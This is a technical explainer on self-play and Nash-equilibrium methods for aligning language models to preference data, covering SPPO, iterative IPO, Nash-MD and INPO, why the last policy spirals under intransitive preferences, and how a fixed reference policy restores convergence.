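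The SPPO paper derives the constant η/2 as an approximation, assuming that many responses are sampled and that each pairwise preference is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the judge instead ranks all responses strictly, the right constant is about 0.54η at η = 1 and close to η when η is very large. The paper uses η/2 partly because intransitive preferences motivated the method.

Since the win rates average 1/2 and the exponential function is convex, log Z_t is at least η/2. The target probabilities therefore add up to more than 100% unless all responses tie. In the first round of the example game, they add up to 100.5% at η = 1, and the fit stays close to multiplicative weights. At η = 10, they add up to 162%. No policy can match these targets, and the fitted policy falls short mainly on the responses with the highest ones.

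SPPO's convergence theorem applies to the version with the exact log Z_t. If every round finds the exact minimum and η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the mixture of all T policies shrinks like 1/√T. The proof applies Freund and Schapire's 1999 result to a policy playing against itself, where its win rate is 1/2. The theorem doesn't cover the last policy, which spirals away from equilibrium in the example game.

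The constant in this rate can be large for a language model. The model doesn't start from an even mixture over a few responses, so ln(1/π_1(y)) replaces ln K, where y is the response that does best against the average. If y has 200 tokens and the starting model gave each a probability of about 37%, then ln(1/π_1(y)) is about 200, and guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 takes a million rounds.

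A guarantee is easier to get if it covers only opponents close to the starting policy. Averaging the same inequality over an opponent's responses shows that, with η tuned to D, any opponent within a KL divergence D of the starting policy beats the average policy with probability at most 1/2 + √(D/(2T)). For D = 10, reducing the excess over 1/2 to five percentage points takes 2,000 rounds. A moderate amount of training could reach these opponents, and they may be the ones a developer cares about.

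Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η = 1,000. At that setting, a response that wins 60% of the time has a target log-ratio of 100, which would multiply its probability by about 10^43. One pass over about 20,000 prompts per round presumably falls far short of that target, so η acts more like an optimizer setting than the theorem's step size. They also evaluated the three resulting models separately, not as a mixture. The theorem therefore doesn't explain SPPO's benchmark results.

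### SPO's experiments with cycles

For small problems, SPO is multiplicative weights followed by averaging. The practical version keeps a queue of recent samples. The current policy produces a new sample, which is rewarded according to how many of the queued samples it beats. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on that reward, and the new sample replaces the oldest in the queue. Swamy and colleagues used queues of 10 to 1,000 samples. The theoretical version returns the mixture of all policies, while the practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

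SPO was tested on the three-option cycles in which repeatedly refitted reward models ended at a single option. Each of the three populations cared about only one pair of options, so the population sizes directly set the minimax probabilities. For a range of sizes, SPO chose the options at almost exactly those probabilities. The reward-model baseline failed even with a randomness bonus a hundred times as strong as SPO's. Less frequent refitting made the baseline settle too early on an arbitrary option, and more frequent refitting made training unstable.

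The frequencies are averages over a run of 50 million steps. They confirm the theorem's guarantee for the average policy, even though the run used a neural network and sampled comparisons instead of exact updates. They do not show whether the policy had stopped changing by the end, because a policy that kept cycling at the right speeds would produce the same averages.

The second experiment shows that motion. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot walks across a plane, and the judge compares where two walks end. A walk loses to one that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, as seen from the starting point, so preferences cycle around the circle as in rock-paper-scissors. Ending farther out is also better, up to a distance of 10. The exact minimax policy is hard to compute, but by symmetry it should favor no direction, and it should stay away from the center.

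During training, the robot's end point moved around the starting point in full circles, at a radius of about 10, with all ten random seeds. The average over training therefore resembles the minimax policy, as the theorem predicts. A checkpoint from any one moment mostly heads in one direction, and a policy that aims slightly ahead of it beats it. Returning the checkpoint that does best on validation data doesn't solve this, since every direction loses to another one.

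### What an average of language models would be

A developer who keeps every checkpoint and picks one at random has to use it for the whole response. Picking a new checkpoint for every token produces a different distribution, in which an answer can start in one policy's style and finish in another's. A 7-billion-parameter model, the size of one that Wu and colleagues trained, takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Three checkpoints are easy to keep, but the bound guarantees nothing after three rounds. With three possible responses, the bound becomes useful at 5,500 checkpoints, which would take 77 terabytes.

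A developer can avoid storing the past networks through distillation, which trains one new network to imitate responses pooled from every round. With enough data and a flexible enough architecture, this network approaches the mixture of past policies. Johannes Heinrich and David Silver used this idea in 2016 for games such as poker, training a second network to imitate the agent's own past play.

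If the total variation distance between the distilled policy and the mixture is δ, their win rates against any opponent differ by at most δ. This distance is measured over whole responses, so small errors at each token add up. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 for the entire response guarantees that δ is no more than 0.1. For a 200-token response, that is an average of 0.0001 per token.

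A queue of old samples changes the opponent during training but doesn't determine which policy the developer keeps. It is also harder to use with prompts, because a response to one prompt can't serve as the opponent for another. Swamy and colleagues therefore recommend sampling at least two new responses per prompt in that case, which makes the latest policy the opponent again. SPPO's data would not have filled a queue anyway, because each of its three rounds uses a different third of the prompts and no prompt has responses from an earlier round.

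The least resource-intensive substitute for the mixture of past policies is to average their networks' parameters. Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, trains against a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of past ones. They present it as a first-order approximation to the mixture. The approximation is inexact because a network's probabilities aren't linear in its parameters.

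The error can be large if the policies are extreme. Consider a softmax policy with one adjustable score per response. Suppose a run in the example game favors a in 4/11 of its rounds, b in 3/11 and c in 4/11, each time by a million to one over each alternative. The mixture of these policies is almost exactly minimax, but averaging their scores gives a policy with probabilities of about (0.44, 0.12, 0.44), which response a beats 58% of the time. The approximation makes sense when the policies differ only slightly, because the two averages then nearly coincide.

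Munos and colleagues tested Nash-EMA on text summarization, with two decay rates and a large language model as the judge. With the longer memory, the averaged network beat the last network of the same run in 66% of comparisons. With the shorter memory it won 48%, which is within the margin of error of a tie. Neither averaged network beat a model trained by plain self-play, winning 49% and 46% of comparisons against it. Munos and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may fit this setting poorly. Averaging parameters also smooths out training noise, which could explain the 66% win rate, and the experiment did not establish that the policies were cycling.

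### Averaging over sampled responses

A mixture uses a lot of computing resources because each of its parts is a network. If the game has only a few dozen responses, each part is a short list of numbers. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses this to solve the game after training, one prompt at a time. The language model writes N responses, a preference model compares every pair, and the algorithm looks for the minimax policy of the resulting N-by-N table. The user receives one response drawn from that policy.

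They propose two ways to solve the table. Best-of-Nash computes the minimax policy by linear programming. Nash Mirror Descent starts from an even mixture of the N responses, runs a variant of multiplicative weights with an extra look-ahead step, and returns the average of the policies from all rounds. The average is the natural output here because computing it takes one addition per response in each round and doesn't require storing a network.

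The guarantee depends on ε, the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model, and on universal coverage, which equals one divided by the base model's probability of its rarest response. If N is large enough, the duality gap is at most three times the product of the two for Best-of-Nash and five times for Nash Mirror Descent.

With the base policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), coverage is 5. If ε is 0.01, Best-of-Nash needs 106 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.15, so no opponent wins more than 57.5% of the time. Nash Mirror Descent would need about 200 rounds on the same table for its weaker guarantee, though running them takes very little compute. For real text, the rarest response is so improbable that the Best-of-Nash bound guarantees nothing. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm of this kind can improve on that bound by more than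 a constant factor.

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and another language model compared the chosen response with a reference answer from the dataset. The table gives the win rates, with draws counted as half a win.

| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
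| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, both methods roughly matched a version of the base model that its developers had trained further with DPO. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, so the small differences between the two methods mean little. The gains over the base model are too large to be due to chance, but they measure quality against a fixed reference answer, not whether some other policy could exploit the trained one.

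The method also moves computation from training to use. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 calls to the preference model for each prompt, although the solver is fast. The method can only choose among responses that the base model already writes. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is still necessary when good responses are too rare to appear in the sample.

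## Iterative IPO and SPPO: why the last policy spirals away from equilibrium

A developer who keeps only the latest network needs to know how its policy changes from round to round, and a guarantee for the average policy does not cover that. If every fit in iterative IPO is exact, each round is one multiplicative-weights update, and game theorists have worked out exactly how that update behaves in self-play.

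### The IPO loss as a multiplicative-weights step

Sample two responses from the latest policy π_t and let the judge pick the winner. Write h(y) = log(π(y)/π_t(y)) for the log-ratio of the new policy to the latest one, which also serves as the reference. The IPO loss is the average over such pairs of

[h(winner) − h(loser) − η/2]²

The target gap is η/2 whichever response wins. But the judge is random, so the target for h(y) − h(y′) is η/2 with probability P(y ≻ y′) and −η/2 otherwise, which averages to η × (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2). Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to h(y) to zero gives

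Σ π_t(y′) × [h(y) − h(y′) − η × (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)] = 0

with the sum running over y′. The weights π_t(y′) add up to one, so h(y) exceeds the average log-ratio by η times the margin of y against π_t. In other words, h(y) = η × P(y ≻ π_t) + constant, which is the multiplicative-weights update.

The derivation doesn't assume transitive preferences. When preferences form a cycle, the pairwise targets are inconsistent and the least-squares fit is a compromise between them. In the first round of the example game at η = 1, the target for a over c is +0.3, because a beats c 80% of the time. The fitted gap is 0.39 − 0.64 = −0.25, so training lowers a relative to c even though a usually beats c.

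Wu and colleagues describe a related method, REBEL, which regresses the difference between two log-ratios on the difference between two win rates. Minimizing its loss gives the same update, with zero error even when the preferences form a cycle. However, REBEL needs an estimate of each response's win rate, while IPO needs only the winner of each pair.

SPPO only approximates the multiplicative-weights update, because its target probabilities add up to slightly more than 100%. Near the minimax policy, the excess is proportional to the square of the distance from that policy, so an exact SPPO round matches a multiplicative-weights round to first order.

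### Very small steps make the policy orbit

As η shrinks, the rounds blend into a continuous motion in which the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate P(y ≻ π) − 1/2. Biologists know this as the replicator equation. To see whether the policy approaches a minimax policy π* that uses all the responses, follow the KL divergence

KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(y) × log(π*(y)/π(y))

Its rate of change is −Σ π*(y) × (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2), which is 50% minus the win rate of π* over π. Every response ties with π*, so every policy does too, and the rate is zero. By this measure, the policy never gets closer to π* or farther from it.

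In the example game, the product π(a)⁴ × π(b)³ × π(c)⁴ stays constant. A run that starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has a KL divergence of 0.122 and follows a closed curve on which the probabilities of a and c each vary between about 16% and 61%.

With more responses, the path need not close exactly, but Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that almost every path still comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Their proof uses a constant of motion, which for multiplicative weights is the KL divergence. It also uses the fact that the motion preserves volume when policies are described by log-ratios, so a small region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. The result also holds for other penalties in place of KL, such as squared distance, even if the two players use different ones. Regret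 in their continuous-time setting falls like 1/t, faster than any guarantee for discrete rounds, yet the policies don't converge, so low regret is no evidence that the latest policy is settling down.

Their theorem covers two learners with separate starting points, with a negligible set of exceptions. Self-play starts both learners at the same point, which could in principle be one of the exceptions. But both facts also hold for a single policy that plays against itself, so the recurrence does too.

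The assumption that π* uses every response is strong. With an even number of responses, a full-support minimax policy exists only by coincidence, because the equations for it generally have no nonzero solution. For a language model, most possible texts lose to the minimax policy. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in such games the KL-like quantity falls at first, as the probability of the losing responses goes to zero, and then levels off. The policy keeps moving among the responses that equilibria use. It can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium at a single response.

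### Every finite step moves the policy outward

With discrete rounds, the change in KL divergence has a simple exact formula. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2

where Z_t is again the number that rescales the probabilities. By convexity, log Z_t is at least η/2, with equality only when all the responses tie. The divergence therefore rises in every round unless the policy is already at equilibrium. Geometrically, the game pushes the policy along the orbit, and a straight step along the tangent of a closed curve ends outside it.

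*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved a nonnegative lower bound on this increase for games with a full-support equilibrium. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that with any constant step size, however small, the policy approaches the boundary, where some responses have zero probability. The discrete updates in these games don't behave like the replicator equation, contrary to what researchers had expected.

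The divergence can't level off at a finite value. If it did, the policy would keep returning near some full-support policy at which the increase is zero. Any such policy is minimax, and the example game has only one minimax policy, where the divergence is zero. The policy can't keep returning near it, because the divergence started above zero and has only risen.

SPPO also moves away from the equilibrium, even though it uses η/2 in place of log Z_t. At the exact minimum of its loss, h(y) equals η times the margin of y, minus κ × exp(h(y)), where κ is the positive number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The margins average to zero under π*, so the divergence rises by κ × Σ π*(y) × exp(h(y)).

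Reducing the step size over time doesn't bring the policy back either, because no round lowers the divergence. A schedule that shrinks fast enough only leaves the policy circling at a finite distance. With η = √(8 ln K/T), the step size that suits the average policy, a run of T rounds that starts near equilibrium in the example game ends about 21% farther away than it began, whatever T is. Longer runs make more turns around the equilibrium but drift less in each.

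### How fast the spiral grows

The growth factor is the number by which one round multiplies a small distance from equilibrium. To find it for the example game, write the policy as (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) plus small deviations d(a), d(b) and d(c) that sum to zero. To first order, one round changes each deviation by η × π*(y) × the margin of y against the displaced policy:

- d(a) changes by η × (4/11) × (−0.4 d(b) + 0.3 d(c))
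- d(b) changes by η × (3/11) × (0.4 d(a) − 0.4 d(c))
- d(c) changes by η × (4/11) × (−0.3 d(a) + 0.4 d(b))

Apart from η, the matrix of this linear map has eigenvalues 0 and ±iω. The imaginary pair means rotation, and ω² is the sum, over the three pairs of responses, of the product of their minimax probabilities times the squared margin between them. That comes to 0.0436. A round multiplies the deviation by 1 ± iηω, whose absolute value is

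growth factor = √(1 + 0.0436η²)

It exceeds 1 for every positive η. The angle of the same complex number gives the number of rounds per turn.

| Step size η | Growth factor | Rounds per turn | Rounds until the distance is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0002 | 301 | about 10,600 |
| 0.3 | 1.002 | 100 | about 1,200 |
| 1 | 1.022 | 30 | 108 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 3 |
| 40 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 1 |

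The last two rows are for iterative IPO and iterative DPO at a penalty weight of 0.1. At η = 1, the distance roughly doubles with each turn.

For any three-way cycle, ω² simplifies to the product of the three margins divided by their sum, which is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 1.1 in the example game. If the cycle comes from a population of people who each have a consistent ranking, the margins sum to at most 0.5 and ω² is at most about 0.009. The growth factor is then at most 1.005 at η = 1 and 1.39 at η = 10. The policy still spirals, but with small steps a developer would need hundreds of rounds to notice it.

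### What the spiral looks like far from equilibrium

The growth factor describes only small deviations. The following table shows exact updates at η = 10 from the usual starting policy.

| Round | a | b | c | Best opponent's win rate | KL divergence from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 64% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4% | 21% | 75% | 64% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.7% | 89% | 76% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.03% | 2% | 88% | 2.5 |
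| 6 | 57% | 43% | 0.004% | 73% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.04% | 90% | 4.6 |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 47% | 53% | 69% | 5.3 |

The best opponent's win rate goes up and down, so a developer who measured it at rounds 8 and 10 would see a large improvement. The KL divergence only rises, and it does so mainly while the policy is changing from one response to another. This is because a policy that almost always gives one response nearly ties with itself, so log Z_t is close to η/2.

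The policy also stays longer at each response as the run goes on. Response c leads for two rounds, then a for four, b for three and c again for seven. By the end of c's second lead, the probability of b is below one in a billion, so b needs many rounds of growth before it can return. A real run with sampled pairs would have stopped producing b long before that, and could get stuck for the same reason as iterative DPO.

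Liu and colleagues ran iterative IPO and SPPO on this game and report that the last iterate of both diverges. They attribute this to the multiplicative-weights update that underlies both methods. If they used the same step size as for iterative DPO, 0.3, the theory predicts a slow outward spiral in which each turn takes about 100 rounds and is about 20% wider than the one before. The simulation results are consistent with the theorem but don't test much beyond it, because the theorem already covers a three-response game with nearly exact updates. They don't show whether a network trained for a handful of rounds moves this way.

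### Keeping part of the old reference and part of the old data

Many developers refresh the reference only partly, or mix older responses into the comparisons. Chen and colleagues model both choices with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reference in round t is proportional to

π_t(y)^α × ref(y)^(1−α)

where ref is a fixed policy. At α = 1 the reference is the latest policy, and at α = 0 it never changes. The responses in the comparisons come from the mixture μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0, where π_0 is another fixed policy, so λ is the share of responses that the latest policy writes. The exact IPO update is then

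π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α × ref(y)^(1−α) × exp(η × P(y ≻ μ_t))

Iterative IPO as described so far has α = λ = 1. (Chen and colleagues write β for the step size, which is η here.)

They study a symmetric cycle of three responses, in which the favored response wins each contest with probability 1/2 + m, and both fixed policies are the even mixture. (Their letter for the margin m is a.) The even mixture is then a resting point for every choice of α, λ and η. It is unstable if

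α² + m²η²λ²/3 > 1

The derivation follows the same steps as for the example game. Near the even mixture, the pull toward the reference shrinks a small deviation to a fraction α of its size. The game adds ηλ/3 times the margin matrix applied to the deviation, and that matrix has eigenvalues ±i√3m. The full update therefore has eigenvalues α ± iηλm/√3, and the left side of the condition is their squared absolute value. The squares of the two terms add because the reference pulls the deviation straight inward while the game pushes it sideways, at a right angle to that pull.

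At α = 1 there is no inward pull, and any sideways push lengthens the deviation, so a fully refreshed reference is unstable at every step size. The only exception is λ = 0, when all the data come from the even mixture, every response ties, and the policy never moves. Below α = 1, stability depends on the step size.

The same paper proves that the policy converges from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

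α + (ηλ/2) × ‖M‖ < 1

where M is the matrix of margins and ‖M‖ is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. To prove this, they compare two runs of the same update. The reference keeps a fraction α of the difference between their log-probabilities. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities at least halves a difference, M then stretches it by at most ‖M‖, and the step multiplies the result by ηλ. If the total factor is below 1, all runs approach one another and end at the same policy. For a 90% cycle (m = 0.4) with λ = 1, the two conditions give the following limits.

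| α | Proven to converge if η is below | Unstable if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 1 | never | 0 |

Halving λ doubles all the limits in the first four rows. For values between a row's two limits, policies that start near the even mixture converge to it, but neither result covers policies that start far away.

The norm can grow with the number of responses K. In the worst case that Chen and colleagues allow for, the condition becomes α + ηλ(K − 1)/4 < 1, which is useless for text because K is so large. Defining the distance between two policies as the largest difference in their log-odds for any pair of responses avoids this dependence on K. A direct calculation shows that each round multiplies this distance by at most α + ηλ/2, so the policy converges whenever that number is below 1.

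With partial refreshing, the log-odds between any two responses also can't end up more than η/(1 − α) from their value under the fixed reference. When α is below 1, an unstable policy therefore settles into a loop of limited size instead of approaching the boundary. The fixed reference usually shifts the resting point away from the minimax policy. This shift doesn't appear in the symmetric cycle because the fixed reference there is already minimax.

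### Simulations on matrices built from HelpSteer

To test these results on less tidy games, Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored 35,331 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took prompts with at least four responses and picked four at random for each, which gave 7,497 small games. For each pair of responses, they drew one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to σ of the difference in scores on that attribute.

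Cycles can appear because different pairs of responses can be compared on different attributes. Response A might beat B on correctness, B might beat C on coherence, and C might beat A on verbosity. Of the 7,497 matrices, 118 contain a cycle and 4,924 are strongly transitive, meaning that the responses can be ranked so that a higher response does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Chen and colleagues dropped the remaining 2,455 matrices.

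They present the results as evidence that oscillation arises broadly with real human feedback. The scores are real, but the cycles come from the random choice of attribute. No one compared these responses in pairs, and a judge who always preferred the more verbose response when verbosity was the chosen attribute would be unusual. The 1.6% share of cyclic matrices therefore doesn't estimate how often people's preferences cycle. If many raters each picked an attribute at random, the preference probability would average over all five attributes, which would probably produce fewer cycles. The simulations are more useful as a test of the formulas on irregular games.

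Each run started from the even mixture, used λ = 0.5 and lasted 3,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues measured oscillation by the variance of each response's probability over time, after an initial period. Averaged over the 118 cyclic matrices, this variance rose with both α and ηλ, as the theory predicts. On some matrices, the policy hardly oscillated at settings that produced wide swings on others. When they replaced the true probabilities of an example matrix with estimates from only five comparisons per pair, they still saw both convergence and lasting oscillation. In parallel runs of iterative DPO, the step size and the share of on-policy data mattered much more than α.

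One of their illustrations doesn't fit their own theory. They plot the first 100 rounds for a single cyclic matrix and write that the policy oscillates without converging at two settings, α = 0.9 with ηλ = 0.4 and α = 0.45 with ηλ = 8. In that matrix, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 73% of the time, and a fourth loses to two of them and ties with the other. The three-response formula gives a growth factor of 0.90 at the first setting, which would imply stability, but it ignores the fourth response and assumes a resting point at the even mixture.

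At the resting point of the full four-response game, the policy gives the responses probabilities of about 27%, 39%, 29% and 6%. The growth factor there is also 0.90, and a full turn takes about 110 rounds. After 50 rounds, before the policy has made half a turn, less than 1% of a small deviation is left. The left side of the convergence condition is 1.008, slightly too large to prove convergence. A tighter bound that accounts for the game's push being mostly sideways gives 0.96, so any two runs get at least 4% closer in every round.

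So the oscillation at (0.9, 0.4) can't persist if the runs used the printed matrix and settings. The oscillation at (0.45, 8) does persist, with a growth factor of about 1.10. The mismatch at (0.9, 0.4) could be a misprint, since ηλ = 4 with α = 0.9 would give a growth factor of 1.03 and a lasting oscillation, or the code may differ from the formula. Neither explanation affects the general finding that larger steps and a more fully refreshed reference make cycling more likely.

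### When one response beats all the others

With a Condorcet winner, the same update converges. Let x be the winner. The minimax policy always answers x, and the logarithm of x's probability changes in each round by

η × (P(x ≻ π_t) − 1/2) − (log Z_t − η/2)

The second part is the same outward drift as before, but the first part now counteracts it. As long as the policy gives any other responses, x beats it more than half the time, so the first part is positive and proportional to η. The drift is proportional to η² when steps are small. A direct calculation shows that if η is less than about three times the smallest margin by which x beats another response, x's probability rises every round and tends to 1.

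A cycle among the losing responses does not prevent this. Suppose the example game also has a response d that beats each of a, b and c 60% of the time, and the starting policy answers d 1% of the time and divides the rest among a, b and c in the proportions 4:3:4. At η = 1, the log-odds of d rise by 0.1 per round, and d reaches 99% after 92 rounds. If d beat each of them only 51% of the time, it would reach 99% after about 920 rounds.

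This is the right answer by the standard of the game, but the policy ends up giving one response even when almost half the judges prefer another, so users lose all variety. Chen and colleagues call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. They prove that if α = 1, preferences are strongly transitive, and the top response does strictly better than the next one against some opponent, then the policy converges to the top response and, after some point, its entropy falls in every round.

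With α below 1, the policy keeps some probability on every response, though often very little. Suppose one response beats another 60% of the time, the fixed reference gives both equal probability, and η = 1. The log-odds of the better response then settle at 0.1/(1 − α), so it gets 73% of the probability at α = 0.9 and 99.995% at α = 0.99. Refreshing the reference almost completely therefore causes nearly the same collapse as refreshing it fully.

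For this case, Chen and colleagues prove that the top response eventually has probability at least

1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1)

where δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap between neighboring responses' win rates against the fixed data policy π_0. They conclude that the choice of reference hardly matters. The bound as stated can fail, however, if the reference strongly favors worse responses. Take two responses, one of which beats the other 90% of the time, with α = 0, λ = 0.5, η = 60 and an even π_0. The bound promises the better response at least 94% of the probability. If the reference gives it a probability of one in 10^10, the exact update gives it only 73%. The reference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the preferences outweigh it only when η/(1 − α) is large enough.

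In the simulations on the 4,924 strongly transitive matrices, the entropy of the final policy fell to nearly zero as α or the step size grew. Chen and colleagues also list a larger share of on-policy data, λ, among the causes of collapse, but when they varied λ separately from the step size, the average final entropy rose slightly.

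## Nash-MD, online IPO and INPO: convergence with a fixed reference policy

Iterative IPO spirals outward because it measures its penalty from wherever the last round ended, so nothing ever pulls the policy back. Several methods instead keep one reference policy for the whole run and charge the policy for leaving it. They aim at the equilibrium of the regularized game, in which τ is the weight of each player's penalty. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium, π_τ, which satisfies

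π_τ(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ)

### Why a constant pull stops the rotation

Multiplicative weights for the regularized game uses each response's win rate minus τ × log(π_t(y)/ref(y)), so a response pays for having risen above its reference probability. Collecting the terms gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t))

This is the partly refreshed reference that Chen and colleagues studied, with α = 1 − ητ. With τ fixed, a smaller step size η brings α closer to 1 but also weakens the game's effect on each update.

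Near π_τ, the inward pull and the sideways push combine as they did in the symmetric cycle. With three responses,

growth factor = √((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²)

For a three-way cycle, ω² is the product of the three equilibrium probabilities times the square of the sum of the three margins. The margins in the example game sum to 1.1, so ω² is 1.21 times the product. At the minimax policy, ω² is 0.0436, as before.

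For small steps, the pull shortens the deviation by a fraction ητ per round, while the sideways push lengthens it by about η²ω²/2. Halving η halves the shortening but quarters the lengthening, so the deviation shrinks overall once η is below 2τ/(τ² + ω²).

With τ = 0.1 and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference, ω² is about 0.041 and the limit on η is about 3.9. At η = 1, the deviation shrinks by 8% per round, whereas plain multiplicative weights would make it grow by 2%. At η = 10, ητ equals 1, so the update gives the old position no weight. The deviation still roughly doubles each round, because the policy overshoots by more than the distance it had to cover. Convergence with a fixed reference therefore also requires a small enough step.

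The pull also works far from equilibrium. With very small steps, KL(π_τ ‖ π) falls at the rate

τ × [KL(π_τ ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π_τ)]

The win rates contribute nothing to this rate, for the same reason that unregularized play stayed at a constant distance from the minimax policy. Only the pull contributes, and its contribution is positive everywhere except at π_τ.

### A linear rate for finite steps

Liu and colleagues proved a bound for finite steps. If the run starts at the reference and η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), then after k rounds

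KL(π_τ ‖ π) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^k × KL(π_τ ‖ ref)

A rate that removes a fixed fraction of the error per round is called linear. At τ = 0.1, the theorem allows a step of at most 0.196. With that step, the bound falls by about 1% per round, so a tenfold reduction takes 234 rounds. Near equilibrium, the growth factor at this step size implies only about 61 rounds, so the bound overestimates the number of rounds needed there by a factor of about four.

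For small τ, the largest allowed step is about 2τ and the bound falls by about τ² per round. Reaching the same bound with a τ ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture with the reference

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, also moves the opponent toward the reference. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the reference:

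mix_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ)

The new policy is then proportional to mix_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ mix_t)). This differs from the update above only in measuring win rates against the mixture. Near the resting point, this shrinks the sideways push as well as the old deviation, and the growth factor becomes (1 − ητ) × √(1 + η²ω²). In the example at τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the factor is 0.918 instead of 0.923, so changing the opponent makes little difference to the rotation.

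What it does simplify is the proof. Munos and colleagues show that each round satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

With a constant step size η, this bound levels off at 2η/τ. With step sizes that shrink as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the last policy's divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or how rare they are under the reference, which matters for text. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01.

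The shrinking step also removes a bias. The language-model version of Nash-MD has this bias because it mixes in the reference with a constant weight β. Calandriello and colleagues showed that, at the resting point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with the stronger regularization τ/(1 − β), and the trained policy is the regularized best response to that mixture. In the example game with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, the trained policy is about (26%, 24%, 50%), and response a beats it 55.5% of the time, whereas no opponent beats π_τ more than 52.9% of the time.

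Sampling from the mixture is also awkward, because its formula applies to whole responses and normalizing it would require a sum over all possible responses. In practice, developers run both networks and mix their next-token predictions. This gives a different distribution from the whole-response mixture, because the normalization at each token depends on the text so far.

### Online IPO: the same equilibrium from a loss on pairs

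Online IPO keeps IPO's loss and its fixed reference but draws both responses from the current policy. The gradient treats the sampled pairs as constants, so it omits how a parameter change affects which responses the policy samples.

Online IPO can converge only to π_τ, the policy that is the regularized best response to itself, even though the IPO loss was not derived from a game.

Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's expected update points in the same direction as the self-play update, with gradients that differ only by a constant factor, 2/τ. In self-play, the policy increases its regularized payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Online IPO raises the probability of the winning response in each pair and lowers that of the losing one, which can make its gradient estimates less noisy than estimates that use one response at a time.

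Neither result shows that training reaches π_τ. Minimizing the loss completely before drawing new pairs would produce steps of size 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, this is the overshooting case with η = 10. Drawing new pairs after each small gradient step avoids this overshooting.

### INPO: a loss for the regularized update

INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced, trains in rounds and samples only from the latest policy. For a winner y and a loser y′, define

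h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ητ × log(ref(y)/ref(y′)) − (1 − ητ) × log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′))

The loss is the average of [h(winner, loser) − η/2]². This is the iterative IPO loss, except that the starting point is a weighted combination of the fixed reference and the latest policy. By the same derivation, its exact minimum is the regularized multiplicative-weights update at the start of this section. Like IPO, INPO needs only the winner of each pair, whereas SPPO needs estimated win rates, which require a number of comparisons that grows quadratically with the number of responses per prompt.

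For the exact update, with steps of 2/(τ(t + 2)), Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32 × max(Bτ, 1)² / (τ²(T + 1))

(Here η is the step size; in the paper, η is its inverse.) The theorem assumes that |log(π(y)/ref(y))| never exceeds B for any response. This holds automatically with exact updates that start from the reference. Each round multiplies the differences between log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the differences never exceed 1/τ. B can therefore be 1/τ, which makes the maximum in the formula 1. This bound is not guaranteed for a network with fitting errors.

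At τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of 0.01 after about 320,000 rounds. The theorem of Liu and colleagues, which covers the same update with a constant step, guarantees it after 235 rounds in the example game. The 1/T rate therefore comes from the shrinking steps and the method of proof, and the update itself can converge much faster. Both theorems assume that each round's update is exact, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

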